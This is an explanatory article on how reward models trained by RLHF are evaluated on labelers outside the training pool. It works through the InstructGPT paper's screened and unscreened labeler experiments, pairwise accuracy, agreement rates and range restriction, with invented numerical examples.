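# Testing reward models on labelers outside the training pool

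## Reward models, screened labelers and the question the test asks

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using people's judgments of its responses. A developer pays workers, called labelers here and annotators or raters in many papers, to compare two responses to the same request and mark the better one. Their choices are used to train a second model, the reward model, which scores any response. The developer then adjusts the language model until its responses score well. Developers use a reward model because training produces far more responses than people could read.

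RLHF became famous with ChatGPT at the end of 2022. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it as now one of several stages in training a language model. AI systems have taken over part of the judging, but leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

A reward model can be trained on the preferences of a fairly small group of people, whom developers often select with a screening test. A developer may then want to know whether the model has learned what people in general prefer or only what this group prefers. One check is to measure how well it predicts the preferences of labelers who supplied none of the training comparisons. The best-known example is InstructGPT, the OpenAI models that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*.

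### From one choice to a score

An earlier OpenAI project trained a model to summarize Reddit posts. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), the paper on that project, includes a comparison chosen for its difficulty. A woman planning her wedding writes that she dreads shopping for a dress. Her mother left when she was 14, and she is afraid of breaking down in front of her future mother-in-law, who is coming along. She also has trouble with her bridal party. Summary A mentions doubts about trying on dresses and about the bridal party. Summary B mentions only that she expects to cry and offend her mother-in-law. A covers more of the post but wrongly attributes to her doubts about trying on dresses. B is accurate but omits most of the story. Four labelers chose A and three chose B.

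Each choice becomes one row of training data containing the post, the preferred summary and the rejected summary, in that order. If a labeler chose A over B, the row is (post, A, B). In this basic format, the row doesn't record who made the choice or how close it was. Many labeling interfaces ask how strongly the labeler prefers one response, but Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce the answer to a binary choice before training. To collect rows faster, Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank between four and nine responses at once. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so nine responses yield 36 comparisons, minus any ties, which the team dropped.

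The reward model itself usually starts life as a language model. Developers replace the last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number r for a request and a response. To turn two such scores into a prediction they use the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The function σ converts any difference between two scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Adding 5 to every score leaves the differences, and therefore the predictions, unchanged, so a score of 1.2 is meaningful only in comparison with other scores.

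Training minimizes the average, over all rows, of a quantity called the loss:

−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

Suppose the model scores summary A at 1.2 and summary B at 0.4. The difference is 0.8 and σ(0.8) is 0.69, so the model puts the chance that a labeler prefers A at 69%. If the labeler chose A, the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37, using the natural logarithm. If the labeler chose B, it is −log 0.31, or 1.17. Raising the preferred response's score relative to the rejected one's therefore lowers the loss. The loss is only 0.05 when the preferred response is ahead by 3, so widening the lead further changes little, but it is 3.05 when the preferred response is behind by 3, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily.

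For all seven labels on the wedding post together, the total loss is lowest when the predicted probability for A is 4/7, about 57%, which corresponds to a score difference of 0.29. The disagreement is reflected only in how small that difference is. The model is a pooled reward model, which gives a summary the same score whoever is judging, so its scores cannot match all seven people's preferences. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the absence of annotator effects among the assumptions of the Bradley–Terry model, and adds that these assumptions often do not hold in practice.

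### Two rates, worked out on ten comparisons

Pairwise accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the reward model scores the labeler's preferred response higher. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) define it formally for comparisons that the model did not see in training. Each comparison gets one point if the preferred response has the higher score, half a point if the scores are equal and zero otherwise. The accuracy is the average number of points per comparison.

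The agreement rate involves no model. It is the share of comparisons on which two labelers choose the same response.

The ten comparisons below are invented, with two labelers who judged the same pairs.

| Comparison | Score of A | Score of B | Higher score | Labeler 1 chose | Labeler 2 chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 0.3 | A | A | A |
| 2 | −0.4 | 1.0 | B | B | B |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | A | A | B |
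| 4 | 1.6 | −0.2 | A | A | A |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.8 | B | B | B |
| 6 | 0.7 | 1.1 | B | B | A |
| 7 | 1.3 | 0.6 | A | B | A |
| 8 | −1.0 | 0.4 | B | B | B |
| 9 | 0.2 | 0.0 | A | A | B |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | equal | A | A |

For Labeler 1, the reward model is right on eight comparisons, wrong on comparison 7 and tied on comparison 10, where it scores both responses equally. A tie counts as half a point, so its pairwise accuracy is 8.5 out of 10, or 85%. For Labeler 2, it is right on six comparisons, wrong on comparisons 3, 6 and 9, and tied on one, so its accuracy is 65%. The two labelers chose the same response on comparisons 1, 2, 4, 5, 8 and 10, so their agreement rate is 60%.

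The model thus matches each of these people more often than they match each other. This happens because they split on four comparisons, and the model matches Labeler 1 on three of those and Labeler 2 on the other. Random guessing would reach about 50% on either rate, so 65% is much less impressive than it sounds.

### What a screen selects for

Developers began to screen labelers strictly after an early project had disappointing results. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes how an outside company, Scale AI, handled that project's quality control by giving labelers test questions, discarding data from low-quality workers and sometimes checking labels against a few made by the researchers. The labelers liked the resulting summaries, but the researchers found them fairly poor. In response, Stiennon and colleagues trained all their labelers to agree with the researchers'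 judgments and monitored that agreement throughout the project.

Screens can select for things other than agreement, and the mildest select for care. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want a language model to use its memory, discarded 151 of 972 judgments because of incomplete response pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behavior. Its instructions did not tell labelers that a more personalized answer was better, so the filter removed inattention without obviously favoring a taste. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites sixty years of behavioral research in which people answer questions without holding any opinion on them, or make one up on the spot. Filtering for care is useful because a reward model that fails to predict such answers has not missed a real preference.

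Skill is harder to isolate, because screening tests can also measure agreement with a company's standards. For Llama 2, its 2023 model, Meta tested labelers on reading and writing, but also on their understanding of its guidelines and their alignment with its criteria for quality. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) points out that Meta's description concerns people who write example responses, and may not cover those who compare them.

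Some projects also screen labelers, or their finished work, for agreement with the researchers. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired labelers using soft cutoffs of 75% agreement with their own labels, both on flagging sensitive text and on comparing responses. *Safe RLHF* (2023) applied a similar standard to finished work, sampling at least a tenth of each batch and accepting the batch only if agreement was at least 90%. It did not require 100%, partly because of the cost and partly because full agreement risked bringing in the research team's own biases.

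An agreement test can't distinguish between these reasons for disagreement. A labeler who matches the researchers on 60% of comparisons may be careless, may read English badly, or may think a summary's accuracy matters more than its coverage. If the researchers had picked summary A for the wedding post, the test would mark three of the seven labelers wrong.

Whether that is a flaw depends on what the labels are for. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for labelers. They may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide, and then agreement with the designers is the right test. They may provide evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have some authority of their own as a representative sample of the population. Selecting for agreement undermines that authority, Coyne argues, because it suppresses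 the independence the authority rests on, and it is just as counterproductive when the labels are meant to show what a community thinks. Coyne classifies InstructGPT as extension and contrasts it with Anthropic's work of the same year, which chose workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations and did not filter on agreement. InstructGPT fits that role imperfectly, because Ouyang and colleagues also wanted labelers who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups, which sounds more like evidence.

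### Two meanings of calibration

Labeler calibration, often just called calibration, means bringing labelers' judgments into line with the researchers' standard. In Lambert's account of a typical six-week contract for preference data, the first weeks are for calibration in roughly this sense, with the developer and the data company narrowing down what they want and expecting to discard more of the early batches.

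Statisticians also use "calibrated" to describe a model's probabilities. A reward model is calibrated if, for example, labelers choose response A in about 70% of the comparisons where the model gives A a 70% chance. Pairwise accuracy doesn't measure this. In the table above, the model gives A an 86% chance on comparison 1 and a 55% chance on comparison 9, but a correct prediction earns one point on either. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends that developers evaluate a reward model on calibration as well as held-out pairwise accuracy.

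The two kinds can conflict. Suppose the researchers decide that accuracy comes first and persuade all seven labelers of the wedding post to choose summary B. A reward model trained on many such unanimous choices will learn wide margins and make near-certain predictions. Its probabilities will be right for labelers from that pool but far too confident for people who never heard the researchers' argument and might still split four to three.

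### Three groups of labelers, one word for two of them

"Every preference benchmark rests on a hiring decision," *Whose Gold?* (2026) begins, and the same goes for a test of a reward model. A developer can score the model on three groups:

- Training labelers supplied the comparisons that the model learned from. The test has to use new comparisons by them, or a high accuracy could be mere memorization.
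- Screened held-out labelers passed the same screening test but supplied no training comparisons.
- Unscreened labelers supplied no training comparisons and never took the screening test.

If a reward model is less accurate on screened held-out labelers than on its training labelers, it probably learned the habits of particular people. A further drop on unscreened labelers suggests that screening made a difference, but it does not show whether the screen selected for care or for taste, because people who skipped the test may be less careful and also have different tastes.

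The InstructGPT paper uses "held-out" for two different groups of labelers within two paragraphs. In one experiment, the held-out labelers come from the same hiring vendors as the training labelers but did not take the screening test. In the next, the researchers divide their own screened labelers into five groups, train on four and call the fifth the held-out group. A sentence such as "the model generalizes to held-out labelers" could therefore mean that it generalizes to unscreened labelers or to other screened ones, which are very different claims.

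Unscreened labelers also differ from the general public. They are paid and usually work from written instructions, and Lambert considers it an open question whether professional labelers follow the instructions or their own values. If they mostly follow the instructions, a reward model could predict the choices of labelers outside the training pool well because they had read the same instructions as the labelers in it.

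A reward model's measured accuracy can depend heavily on which people it is tested on. Suppose half of the candidate labelers prefer short answers, half prefer long ones, and they are otherwise alike. The researchers prefer short answers, and their screening test consists of comparisons decided by length, so everyone who passes prefers short answers. A reward model trained on some of those who passed will score short answers higher and, on comparisons of this sort, will predict the others' choices perfectly. Its accuracy on people who never took the test will be 50%. Now suppose everyone in the population prefers short answers. The screen rejects no one, and the reward model again predicts new screened labelers perfectly. A developer who tests only on screened held-out labelers gets 100% in both cases, and so can't tell whether those labelers share the public's preferences or only passed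 the same filter as the training labelers.

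## What InstructGPT measured and what it left unmeasured

A developer can tell those two cases apart only by testing the reward model on people who never took the screening test. Ouyang and colleagues had the means to do this, since they hired a group of unscreened labelers for InstructGPT. In a separate experiment, they measured how well reward models predict the choices of labelers who supplied none of the training comparisons, but all of those labelers had passed the screen. The unscreened labelers compared the outputs of language models, and the paper doesn't report how well a reward model predicts their choices.

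### How OpenAI chose its labelers

The screening test had four parts:

1. Candidates flagged sensitive text in a set of prompts (requests to the model) and responses that the researchers had already labeled. Sensitive text meant anything that could stir strong negative feelings, whether toxic, sexual, violent, judgmental or political. The soft cutoff was 75% agreement with the researchers.
2. Candidates ranked several responses to the same prompt by overall quality. The soft cutoff was again 75% agreement with the researchers.
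3. Candidates wrote their own responses to a few delicate prompts, and the researchers marked each one from 1 to 7. The soft cutoff was an average of 6.
4. Candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. This part had no cutoff.

The researchers' judgment was the standard for the first three parts. The fourth instead asked candidates what they felt able to judge. Ouyang and colleagues wanted a team that could collectively recognize sensitive text about many kinds of people, but for legal reasons they couldn't hire by demographic group. They made the final choice subjectively, from anonymized results, using the cutoffs as guides.

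A 75% cutoff on comparisons is stricter than it may sound. In the earlier summarization project by Stiennon and colleagues, researchers agreed with each other only 73 ± 4% of the time. If the InstructGPT researchers disagreed about as often, a candidate could reach 75% only if they shared the researchers' taste unusually closely or if the test comparisons were easier than those in the everyday work.

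The paper also doesn't give the number of candidates who failed the screening test. Screened and unscreened labelers from the same sources would be much alike if one in twenty candidates failed, but they might be very different if three quarters did.

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI. They kept the group small so that they could stay in close contact with it. They trained the labelers at the start, wrote detailed instructions for each task, answered questions in a shared chat room and revised the instructions during the project. Calibration therefore continued long after the screening test, as labelers heard the same answers to the same hard cases.

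Ouyang and colleagues sent the labelers a voluntary, anonymous survey, and 19 people replied. About three quarters of them were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had at least an undergraduate degree. Just over half described themselves as Southeast Asian and almost a third as white. The largest nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%. All 19 agreed that the instructions made their task clear. Each respondent accounts for about 5% of the sample, and the labelers who didn't reply may have differed from those who did. The results aren't broken down by whether labelers were screened, so they don't show whether the unscreened labelers had similar backgrounds.

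### First experiment: unscreened labelers compare language models

For the first experiment, Ouyang and colleagues hired unscreened labelers from the vendors that supplied the training labelers. Both groups compared responses from several language models.

GPT-3 was OpenAI's general language model, trained to continue text but not specifically to follow instructions. The supervised model was GPT-3 after further training on example responses that labelers had written. InstructGPT was the supervised model after reinforcement learning with the reward model. All three came in sizes of 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

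Ouyang and colleagues measured each model's win rate, the share of comparisons in which labelers preferred its response to one from the largest supervised model. They chose that model as the baseline because its performance fell near the middle of the range. They ran the comparisons on prompts that customers had sent to InstructGPT models and, because those prompts might put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, also on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3.

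The unscreened labelers ranked the models much as the training labelers did, and they still preferred all the InstructGPT models to the GPT-3 baselines by a wide margin. The paper charts their win rates but doesn't print the values. In its most quoted figures, labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the largest GPT-3 in 85 ± 3% of direct comparisons, and in 71 ± 4% when GPT-3's prompt included some worked examples. The paper doesn't break those figures down by labeler group.

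This result is useful because if OpenAI had trained a model that pleased only its own 40 contractors, people outside that group would probably have liked its outputs less. But the result is about language models and involves the reward model only indirectly.

### Second experiment: reward models predict screened labelers

The second experiment tested reward models directly. Ouyang and colleagues divided the training labelers into five groups that had each supplied roughly the same amount of comparison data. With about 40 labelers, each group would have around eight people if they all worked at a similar pace. The researchers trained a reward model with 6 billion parameters on the comparisons from four groups and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until each group had been held out once. They also used three random seeds so that one lucky or unlucky run would not decide the result. A seed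 fixes the chance elements of a training run, such as the order of the data.

The reward models' pairwise accuracy was 72.4 ± 0.4% on labelers from the four training groups and 69.6 ± 0.9% on labelers from the fifth. The appendix calls both figures validation accuracies, so the first presumably comes from new comparisons by the training labelers. The gap is 2.8 percentage points, though it is uncertain because there were so few labelers. The models' advantage over random guessing, which would score 50%, was about an eighth smaller on the held-out labelers. The 72.4% is a stronger result than it seems, because labelers disagree with each other on more than a quarter of comparisons and no single scoring rule can match them all.

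The appendix almost certainly swaps the terms "intra-group" and "inter-group". Intra-group accuracy should be the accuracy on the groups that the model trained on, and inter-group accuracy should be the accuracy on the fifth group. But the appendix gives 72.4% as the inter-group figure and 69.6% as the intra-group figure, which would mean that the reward models predicted the preferences of new labelers better than those of the labelers they trained on. The main text assigns 69.6% to the held-out group and calls the difference a small decrease. The version that Ouyang and colleagues published at NeurIPS in 2022 is more confusing, because its main text keeps the claim about held-out labelers but omits both accuracies, which appear only in the supplement with the terms still swapped.

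The fifth group may also have helped create the training data. Labelers had written about a fifth of the prompts behind the training comparisons (6,623 of 33,207), and most of the responses came from models trained on labelers' example responses. Ouyang and colleagues describe splitting the comparisons by labeler, but they don't describe removing the prompts and examples that the fifth group had written. If these stayed in, the 69.6% may be too high, though probably not by much.

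The more important limit is that everyone in the fifth group had passed the researchers' screening test and worked from the same instructions as the other four groups. In the appendix, the researchers claim good generalization only to new people "drawn from the same set as the training labelers". The experiment is good evidence that the reward models had learned more than the quirks of particular individuals, but it couldn't have detected a preference that all five groups shared because of the screening.

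### The missing measurement

Putting the results of the paper side by side leaves one gap.

| Measure | Training labelers | Screened held-out labelers | Unscreened labelers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against the largest supervised model | charted | does not apply | charted, similar to training labelers |
| Reward model's pairwise accuracy | 72.4 ± 0.4% | 69.6 ± 0.9% | no figure |
| Agreement rate within the group | 72.6 ± 1.5% | same people as training labelers | 77.3 ± 1.3% |

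Even if unscreened labelers like InstructGPT as much as the training labelers do, the reward model behind it may not predict their choices as well. One reason is that so many of the comparisons with GPT-3 were easy. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asks in French for a short story about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 responded with three more writing prompts, while InstructGPT began the story. The researchers picked this prompt as an illustration but didn't pick among the responses. People who disagree about how long, cautious or chatty a response should be would nearly all choose the story, so their agreement on it is very weak evidence that they have the same tastes.

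Two groups can also have the same win rate while disagreeing about individual responses. Ouyang and colleagues report a win rate of 73.4 ± 2% for InstructGPT against the supervised model. Suppose the training labelers and the unscreened labelers judge the same 100 pairs of responses from these two models, with one verdict per group on each pair, and each group chooses InstructGPT 73 times. They could choose it on the same 73 pairs. Or the unscreened labelers could choose it on all 27 pairs where the training labelers rejected it, and on only 46 of the other 73. The groups would then agree on just 46 pairs, and a reward model that predicted the training labelers perfectly would have a pairwise accuracy of 46% on the unscreened labelers, slightly worse than chance. Such extreme disagreement is unlikely, but equal win rates don't rule it out.

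In the same example, a rule that always picks InstructGPT, without looking at the responses, would be right 73% of the time for both groups, about as high as the reward models' accuracy on their own training labelers. Against GPT-3, the rule would be right about 85% of the time, based on the published figure. So always picking the better model can give high and equal accuracy for both groups on comparisons between a good model and a weaker one. The reward models' task was harder because most of their training comparisons were between responses from supervised models, where there was often no obvious winner.

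The win rates do support a weaker conclusion about the reward model. If unscreened labelers prefer InstructGPT to the supervised model, as their similar ranking of the models suggests, then the reward model must have rewarded some things that they value too. These could be fairly basic. InstructGPT was better than GPT-3 at attempting the assigned task and at obeying explicit limits such as a maximum length. On tasks where the response should contain only information from the prompt, it made up facts roughly half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%). A reward model could be right about all of this and still predict unscreened labelers' preferences poorly wherever people's tastes differ.

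The gap is frustrating because OpenAI seems to have had nearly everything it needed to fill it. It already had the unscreened labelers' comparisons, which are the input for a test of pairwise accuracy, and only needed to score the same responses with the reward model.

They would have needed to do the same for the training labelers, because OpenAI had changed the instructions. Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. One of the paper's prompts asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. GPT-3 responded with a list of unrelated questions, and InstructGPT offered some tips. A labeler who puts helpfulness first would choose the tips, but might well reject them under the later instructions. A reward model trained on the earlier choices would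 then get this comparison wrong even for a labeler whose choices it was trained on. Low accuracy on unscreened labelers could therefore reflect the new instructions, the new people or both. Both groups took part in the evaluations, so comparing the reward model's accuracy on each group's evaluation data would have largely removed the problem.

### Why did unscreened labelers agree more?

The unscreened labelers agreed with each other 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time, more often than the training labelers, who agreed 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time. The reverse might be expected, because the training labelers were selected for agreement with the same researchers. Ouyang and colleagues remark that both rates are high for such a complex task but don't discuss the difference.

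Labelers who pass a screening test for agreement with the researchers can still disagree often with each other. Suppose two labelers each match the researchers on 75 of 100 comparisons. They agree with each other on all 100 if they depart from the researchers on the same 25, but on only 50 if they depart on different ones. The screening test therefore only loosely constrained how far the labelers would agree among themselves. A difference of almost five points in the unexpected direction still needs some explanation, and the paper leaves several open.

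The two rates may come from different comparisons. Unscreened labelers supplied no training data, so their rate presumably comes from the evaluations, which included many lopsided comparisons with GPT-3. The rate for training labelers may come partly or wholly from training comparisons, where the responses were more alike. A modest difference in the share of easy comparisons would be enough to produce the gap, even with no difference between the labelers. If, purely for illustration, any two labelers agreed on 95% of easy comparisons and 65% of hard ones, they would agree on 72.5% of a set with 25% easy comparisons and 77.3% of a set with 41% easy ones.

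The change of instructions could have a similar effect. The final instructions contain specific rules for trading one aim against another. A labeler should usually rate the more truthful and harmless response higher, unless the other response is much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medical or legal advice. Two new labelers who apply the same rule may agree more often than two experienced labelers who had only a general instruction to put helpfulness first. If the figure for the training labelers includes work from early in the project, it also includes disagreements from when the instructions were still unclear.

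Ouyang and colleagues don't give the number of unscreened labelers or describe their backgrounds. A handful of people of similar age, education and nationality could easily agree with each other more than 40 contractors from several countries would. The screen may even have made the training labelers more varied, since its fourth part was meant to assemble a team familiar with many different groups.

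The two groups may also have handled ties differently. The labeling interface encouraged labelers to mark responses of similar quality as tied. The paper doesn't explain how ties count toward the agreement rate, so one group could have a higher or lower rate just because it marked more ties.

None of these explanations requires the unscreened labelers to share the training labelers' preferences. The unscreened labelers could agree with each other because they all like what the training labelers like, or because they all like something else. A reward model trained on screened labelers would do badly if they like something else, but if they share the training labelers' preferences, it might predict their choices even better than the training labelers' own, since theirs are more consistent. Researchers could find out by having both groups judge the same comparisons and calculating how often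 a member of one group agrees with a member of the other. This doesn't require a reward model, but the paper doesn't report this figure either.

### What the researchers claimed

Ouyang and colleagues present these results under a heading that says their models generalize to the preferences of held-out labelers who produced no training data. They give the win rates first and conclude that InstructGPT isn't simply overfitting to its training labelers, meaning that it hasn't just learned what pleases those particular people. They then offer the reward model accuracies as further evidence. Each experiment supports a version of the claim, but "held-out" refers to a different group of labelers in each, so a reader could easily and mistakenly conclude that reward models predicted the preferences of unscreened labelers with 69.6% accuracy.

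Ouyang and colleagues are much more cautious elsewhere in the paper. In the introduction, they call the test with unscreened labelers preliminary and say more work is needed on broader groups of users and on inputs where people disagree about what the model should do. In Section 5.2, "Who are we aligning to?", they list the people whose preferences influenced the model. The training labelers were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they disagreed with each other on about 27% of comparisons. The researchers wrote the labelers' instructions and settled the edge cases. OpenAI's customers supplied most of the prompts. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waitlist that had begun with its own employees, which biased the group toward OpenAI's networks. Ouyang and colleagues say they are not claiming that any of these groups is the right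 source of preferences, and that no system can match everyone's preferences at once.

Section 5.3 adds that the contractors are clearly not representative of everyone who will use the models or be affected by them. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor label most of the comparisons. When a reward model's prediction differs from the only label, the model may have misjudged a widely shared preference, or the labeler may have been in a minority. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated labels could help identify where labelers disagree, and therefore where a single model is unlikely to suit everyone. They also doubt that the average preference is always the right target, and suggest that when a text mainly affects a minority group, the preferences of labelers from that group might deserve more weight. The limitations section of the conference version omits the discussion of repeated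 labels.

On its website, OpenAI acknowledged that drawing on labelers, researchers and customers to shape the training data did not guarantee that the models would match the preferences of any broader group, and it presented the two experiments as a way to investigate this. Both are weak tests of this. The broadest group in either experiment was the unscreened labelers, who were still paid contractors from the same vendors and presumably worked from OpenAI's written instructions. Neither experiment included the general public or even the product's users.

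### Have other developers repeated the experiments?

InstructGPT is long obsolete, and a later developer could have supplied the missing figure for a newer model. A brief search in October 2026 found no developer report that repeats either experiment, but the search was too limited to rule one out.

A test in *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its model of that name, comes somewhat close. Meta collected a set of prompts on helpfulness and another on safety, and asked annotators to rate the quality of the model's answers from 1 to 7, with three reviews of each answer. It then plotted its reward models' average scores against these ratings. The answers that people rated higher generally received higher scores, and Meta concluded that the reward models were well calibrated with human preference. (This is a looser use of "calibrated" than the statistical one, since it concerns scores and ratings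 instead of probabilities.)

It is unclear from the description of Meta's test whether the annotators were new people or the ones who supplied the training comparisons, so the test can't show a gap in accuracy between training labelers and held-out ones. Averaging the reviewers' scores would also make such a gap hard to see. If two reviewers give an answer a 6 and the third gives it a 2, the average is about 4.7, and a reward model that gives the answer a middling score looks accurate even though it matches none of the three.

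## Deciding which claim the test is meant to support

A developer who reports that a reward model generalizes to held-out labelers could be making any of three claims:

- The model has learned more than the habits of the individual people who trained it.
- Screening brought the labelers to the researchers' standard.
- People in general share the preferences that the model learned.

To support the claim about individuals, the developer only needs to split the labeler pool, train the model on comparisons from one part, and check whether it predicts new comparisons by those labelers more accurately than comparisons by the rest. All the labelers can have passed the same screening test, as in InstructGPT's five-group experiment, because the claim is only about members of that pool.

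The claim about screening can be tested without a reward model. The researchers label a fresh set of comparisons themselves, then check how often screened labelers and people who never took the screening test match those labels. If both groups match them 85% of the time, the screen made no difference. Both groups need the same instructions and training, or the developer may credit the screen with an improvement that came from the training.

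To support a claim about people in general, the developer has to define that population (as the product's users, say, or the adults of a particular country) and then sample labelers from it without filtering them for agreement.

A result with unscreened labelers can easily support the claim that screening made a difference while weakening the claim that the preferences are widely shared, or the reverse. If the reward model predicts unscreened labelers as well as screened ones, the preferences may be widely shared, but the screen may have changed nothing. If it predicts them much less well, the screen probably did change something, but the preferences may not be shared. In that case, the developer can defend both claims only by showing that the screen removed careless people and not people with different tastes.

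### From a small held-out gap to shared preferences

The held-out gap is the reward model's pairwise accuracy on new comparisons by its training labelers minus its pairwise accuracy on held-out labelers. For InstructGPT's screened held-out labelers it was 2.8 percentage points. An argument from a small gap to widely shared preferences needs four premises:

1. The reward model predicts the held-out labelers almost as well as it predicts its training labelers, and clearly better than chance.
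2. The held-out labelers supplied none of the training comparisons.
3. If a reward model predicts new people this well, they share the preferences that it learned from its training labelers.
4. The held-out labelers represent people in general.

The developer can measure the accuracies and check who supplied the data. The accuracies have to be well above chance, because random guessing would also produce a gap of about zero. It is plausible to infer shared preferences from accurate prediction, but the accuracy could have other causes, which the end of this section covers.

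The argument wrongly assumes that the held-out labelers represent people in general. If they passed the screen, the developer picked them partly because they agree with the researchers, and that agreement might set them apart from other people. Testing on a thousand screened labelers would give a more precise estimate of the model's accuracy on screened labelers, but it would still provide no information about the people who failed the screen. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* describes the equivalent mistake in studies of admissions tests as a fallacy of composition, which means inferring that something is true of a whole group because it is true of part of it.

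The first three premises support the narrower conclusion that people who would pass this screen and work from these instructions share the preferences. That may be enough for a developer who wants labelers to extend the researchers' judgment.

Unscreened labelers are a better sample, but they have already been selected in other ways. In *Construct-level predictive validity of educational attainment and intellectual aptitude tests*, McManus, Dewberry and colleagues (2013) describe three nested groups in the selection of British medical students: everyone who might have applied, those who did apply and those who got in. Applicants have already selected themselves, partly by guessing at their chances. Labeling has three similar groups: the public, people who sign up for labeling work and people who pass the screen. There may be further filters in between. In *The Consensus Trap*, a review of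 346 papers, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) report that annotators are commonly chosen by their past accuracy, their speed and how rarely they disagree with others. Labelers chosen this way have already been screened, even if the developer didn't screen them.

### Range restriction

Selecting people on a trait leaves less variation in that trait among those selected. Statisticians call this range restriction, and it can badly mislead anyone who studies only the selected group.

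Medical schools choose students partly by their school grades, but they can check how well grades predict later performance only among the students they admitted, nearly all of whom had high grades. McManus and colleagues compared selection measures such as grades and aptitude tests with later exam results in six studies. The average correlation among admitted students was only 0.171. After correcting for range restriction, unreliable measurement and the ceiling on top grades, they estimated that it would be 0.450 across the full range of applicants. In their extreme example, every admitted student has three As, so grades can't predict which of them will do best, but it doesn't follow that an applicant with three Es would do just as well. They quote the psychologist Cyril Burt, who called this sort of inference a "time-honoured fallacy" in 1943.

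For reward models, the restricted trait is agreement with the researchers. Across the whole population, the model will probably predict people better the closer their preferences are to the researchers'. Screening removes the people who agree with the researchers least. Among those who remain, the model's accuracy may vary so little that it seems not to matter whom the developer hires. Range restriction made a useful predictor look weak in the medical studies, but here it can make a reward model look accurate for more people than it is.

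Selecting a narrow group can also distort a comparison between two traits. *The Six Challenges for Personality, Intelligence, Cognitive Skills, and Life Outcomes Research* gives the example of college students, who may vary less in intelligence than the population but almost as much in personality. A study of students could then make personality look more important for success than it is. Similarly, if a screen for labelers removes most differences in taste but leaves some carelessness, nearly all the remaining disagreement will be due to mistakes. The developer might then conclude that people in general disagree mostly by mistake.

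McManus and colleagues could estimate the missing correlations because they knew the grades of rejected applicants as well as admitted ones. A developer who keeps rejected candidates' screening scores has some of the same information. But if the model is about equally accurate on everyone who passed, the developer has no trend to extrapolate below the cutoff, and collecting comparisons from other people is the only dependable way to measure how well the model predicts them.

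### One invented population in three versions

Suppose 60% of people share the researchers' preferences on every comparison but choose the wrong response, by their own lights, 10% of the time. The other 40% differ between three versions of the example:

- Everyone alike: they are the same as the 60%.
- Different tastes: they have the opposite preference on 30% of comparisons, the contested ones, and share the researchers' preferences on the rest. They also err 10% of the time.
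- Less care: they share the researchers' preferences on every comparison but err 34% of the time.

All errors are independent. The screening test compares candidates with error-free labels from the researchers and has a cutoff of 75%. The 60% match those labels 90% of the time and pass. In the different-tastes version, the 40% match them on 90% of uncontested comparisons, but on only 10% of contested ones, where they match by mistake:

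0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.66

In the less-care version they match 1 − 0.34 = 0.66 of the labels. They fail in both versions, for entirely different reasons, with the same score. (This assumes a long test. On a test of 20 comparisons, about 28% of them would reach the cutoff by luck.)

The developer trains a pooled reward model on labels from some of the people who passed, and the model learns to always score the researchers' preferred response higher.

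Screened held-out labelers choose the researchers' preferred response 90% of the time, so the model's accuracy on them is 90% in all three versions. Its accuracy is also 90% on new comparisons by the training labelers, so the held-out gap is zero.

If unscreened labelers are a random sample of the population, the model's accuracy on them is still 90% in the version where everyone is alike. In the other two versions it is 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.66 = 80.4%.

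Two people in the 40% group have the same preferences, so they agree when both choose the response they prefer or both err. With an error rate of 10%, they agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time, in both the everyone-alike and different-tastes versions. With an error rate of 34%, they agree 0.66² + 0.34² = 55.1% of the time, not much more than the 50% expected if they flipped coins.

If the developer could fit annotator-specific models perfectly to each labeler, accuracy on unscreened labelers in the different-tastes version would rise from 80.4% to 90%, a gain of 9.6 points. In the less-care version it wouldn't rise, because the best guess about a careless person's choice is still the response that person prefers, and the pooled model already picks it. There is also no gain when everyone is alike, since the pooled model already fits them all.

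| | Everyone alike | Different tastes | Less care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on screened held-out labelers | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy on unscreened labelers | 90% | 80.4% | 80.4% |
| Agreement rate within the 40% group | 82% | 82% | 55.1% |
| Gain from annotator-specific models | 0 points | 9.6 points | 0 points |
| Did screening change the labeler pool? | no | yes, its tastes | yes, its care |
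| Do people share the preferences? | yes | not on contested comparisons | yes |

As in the earlier example of short and long answers, a test on screened held-out labelers alone can't tell the versions apart. Testing on unscreened labelers shows whether the screen mattered, but a result of 80.4% could mean that two fifths of the population disagree with the researchers on contested comparisons, or that everyone agrees with them and some people label carelessly. To find out which, the developer needs to check whether the people whose choices the model mispredicts agree with each other or with their own earlier choices.

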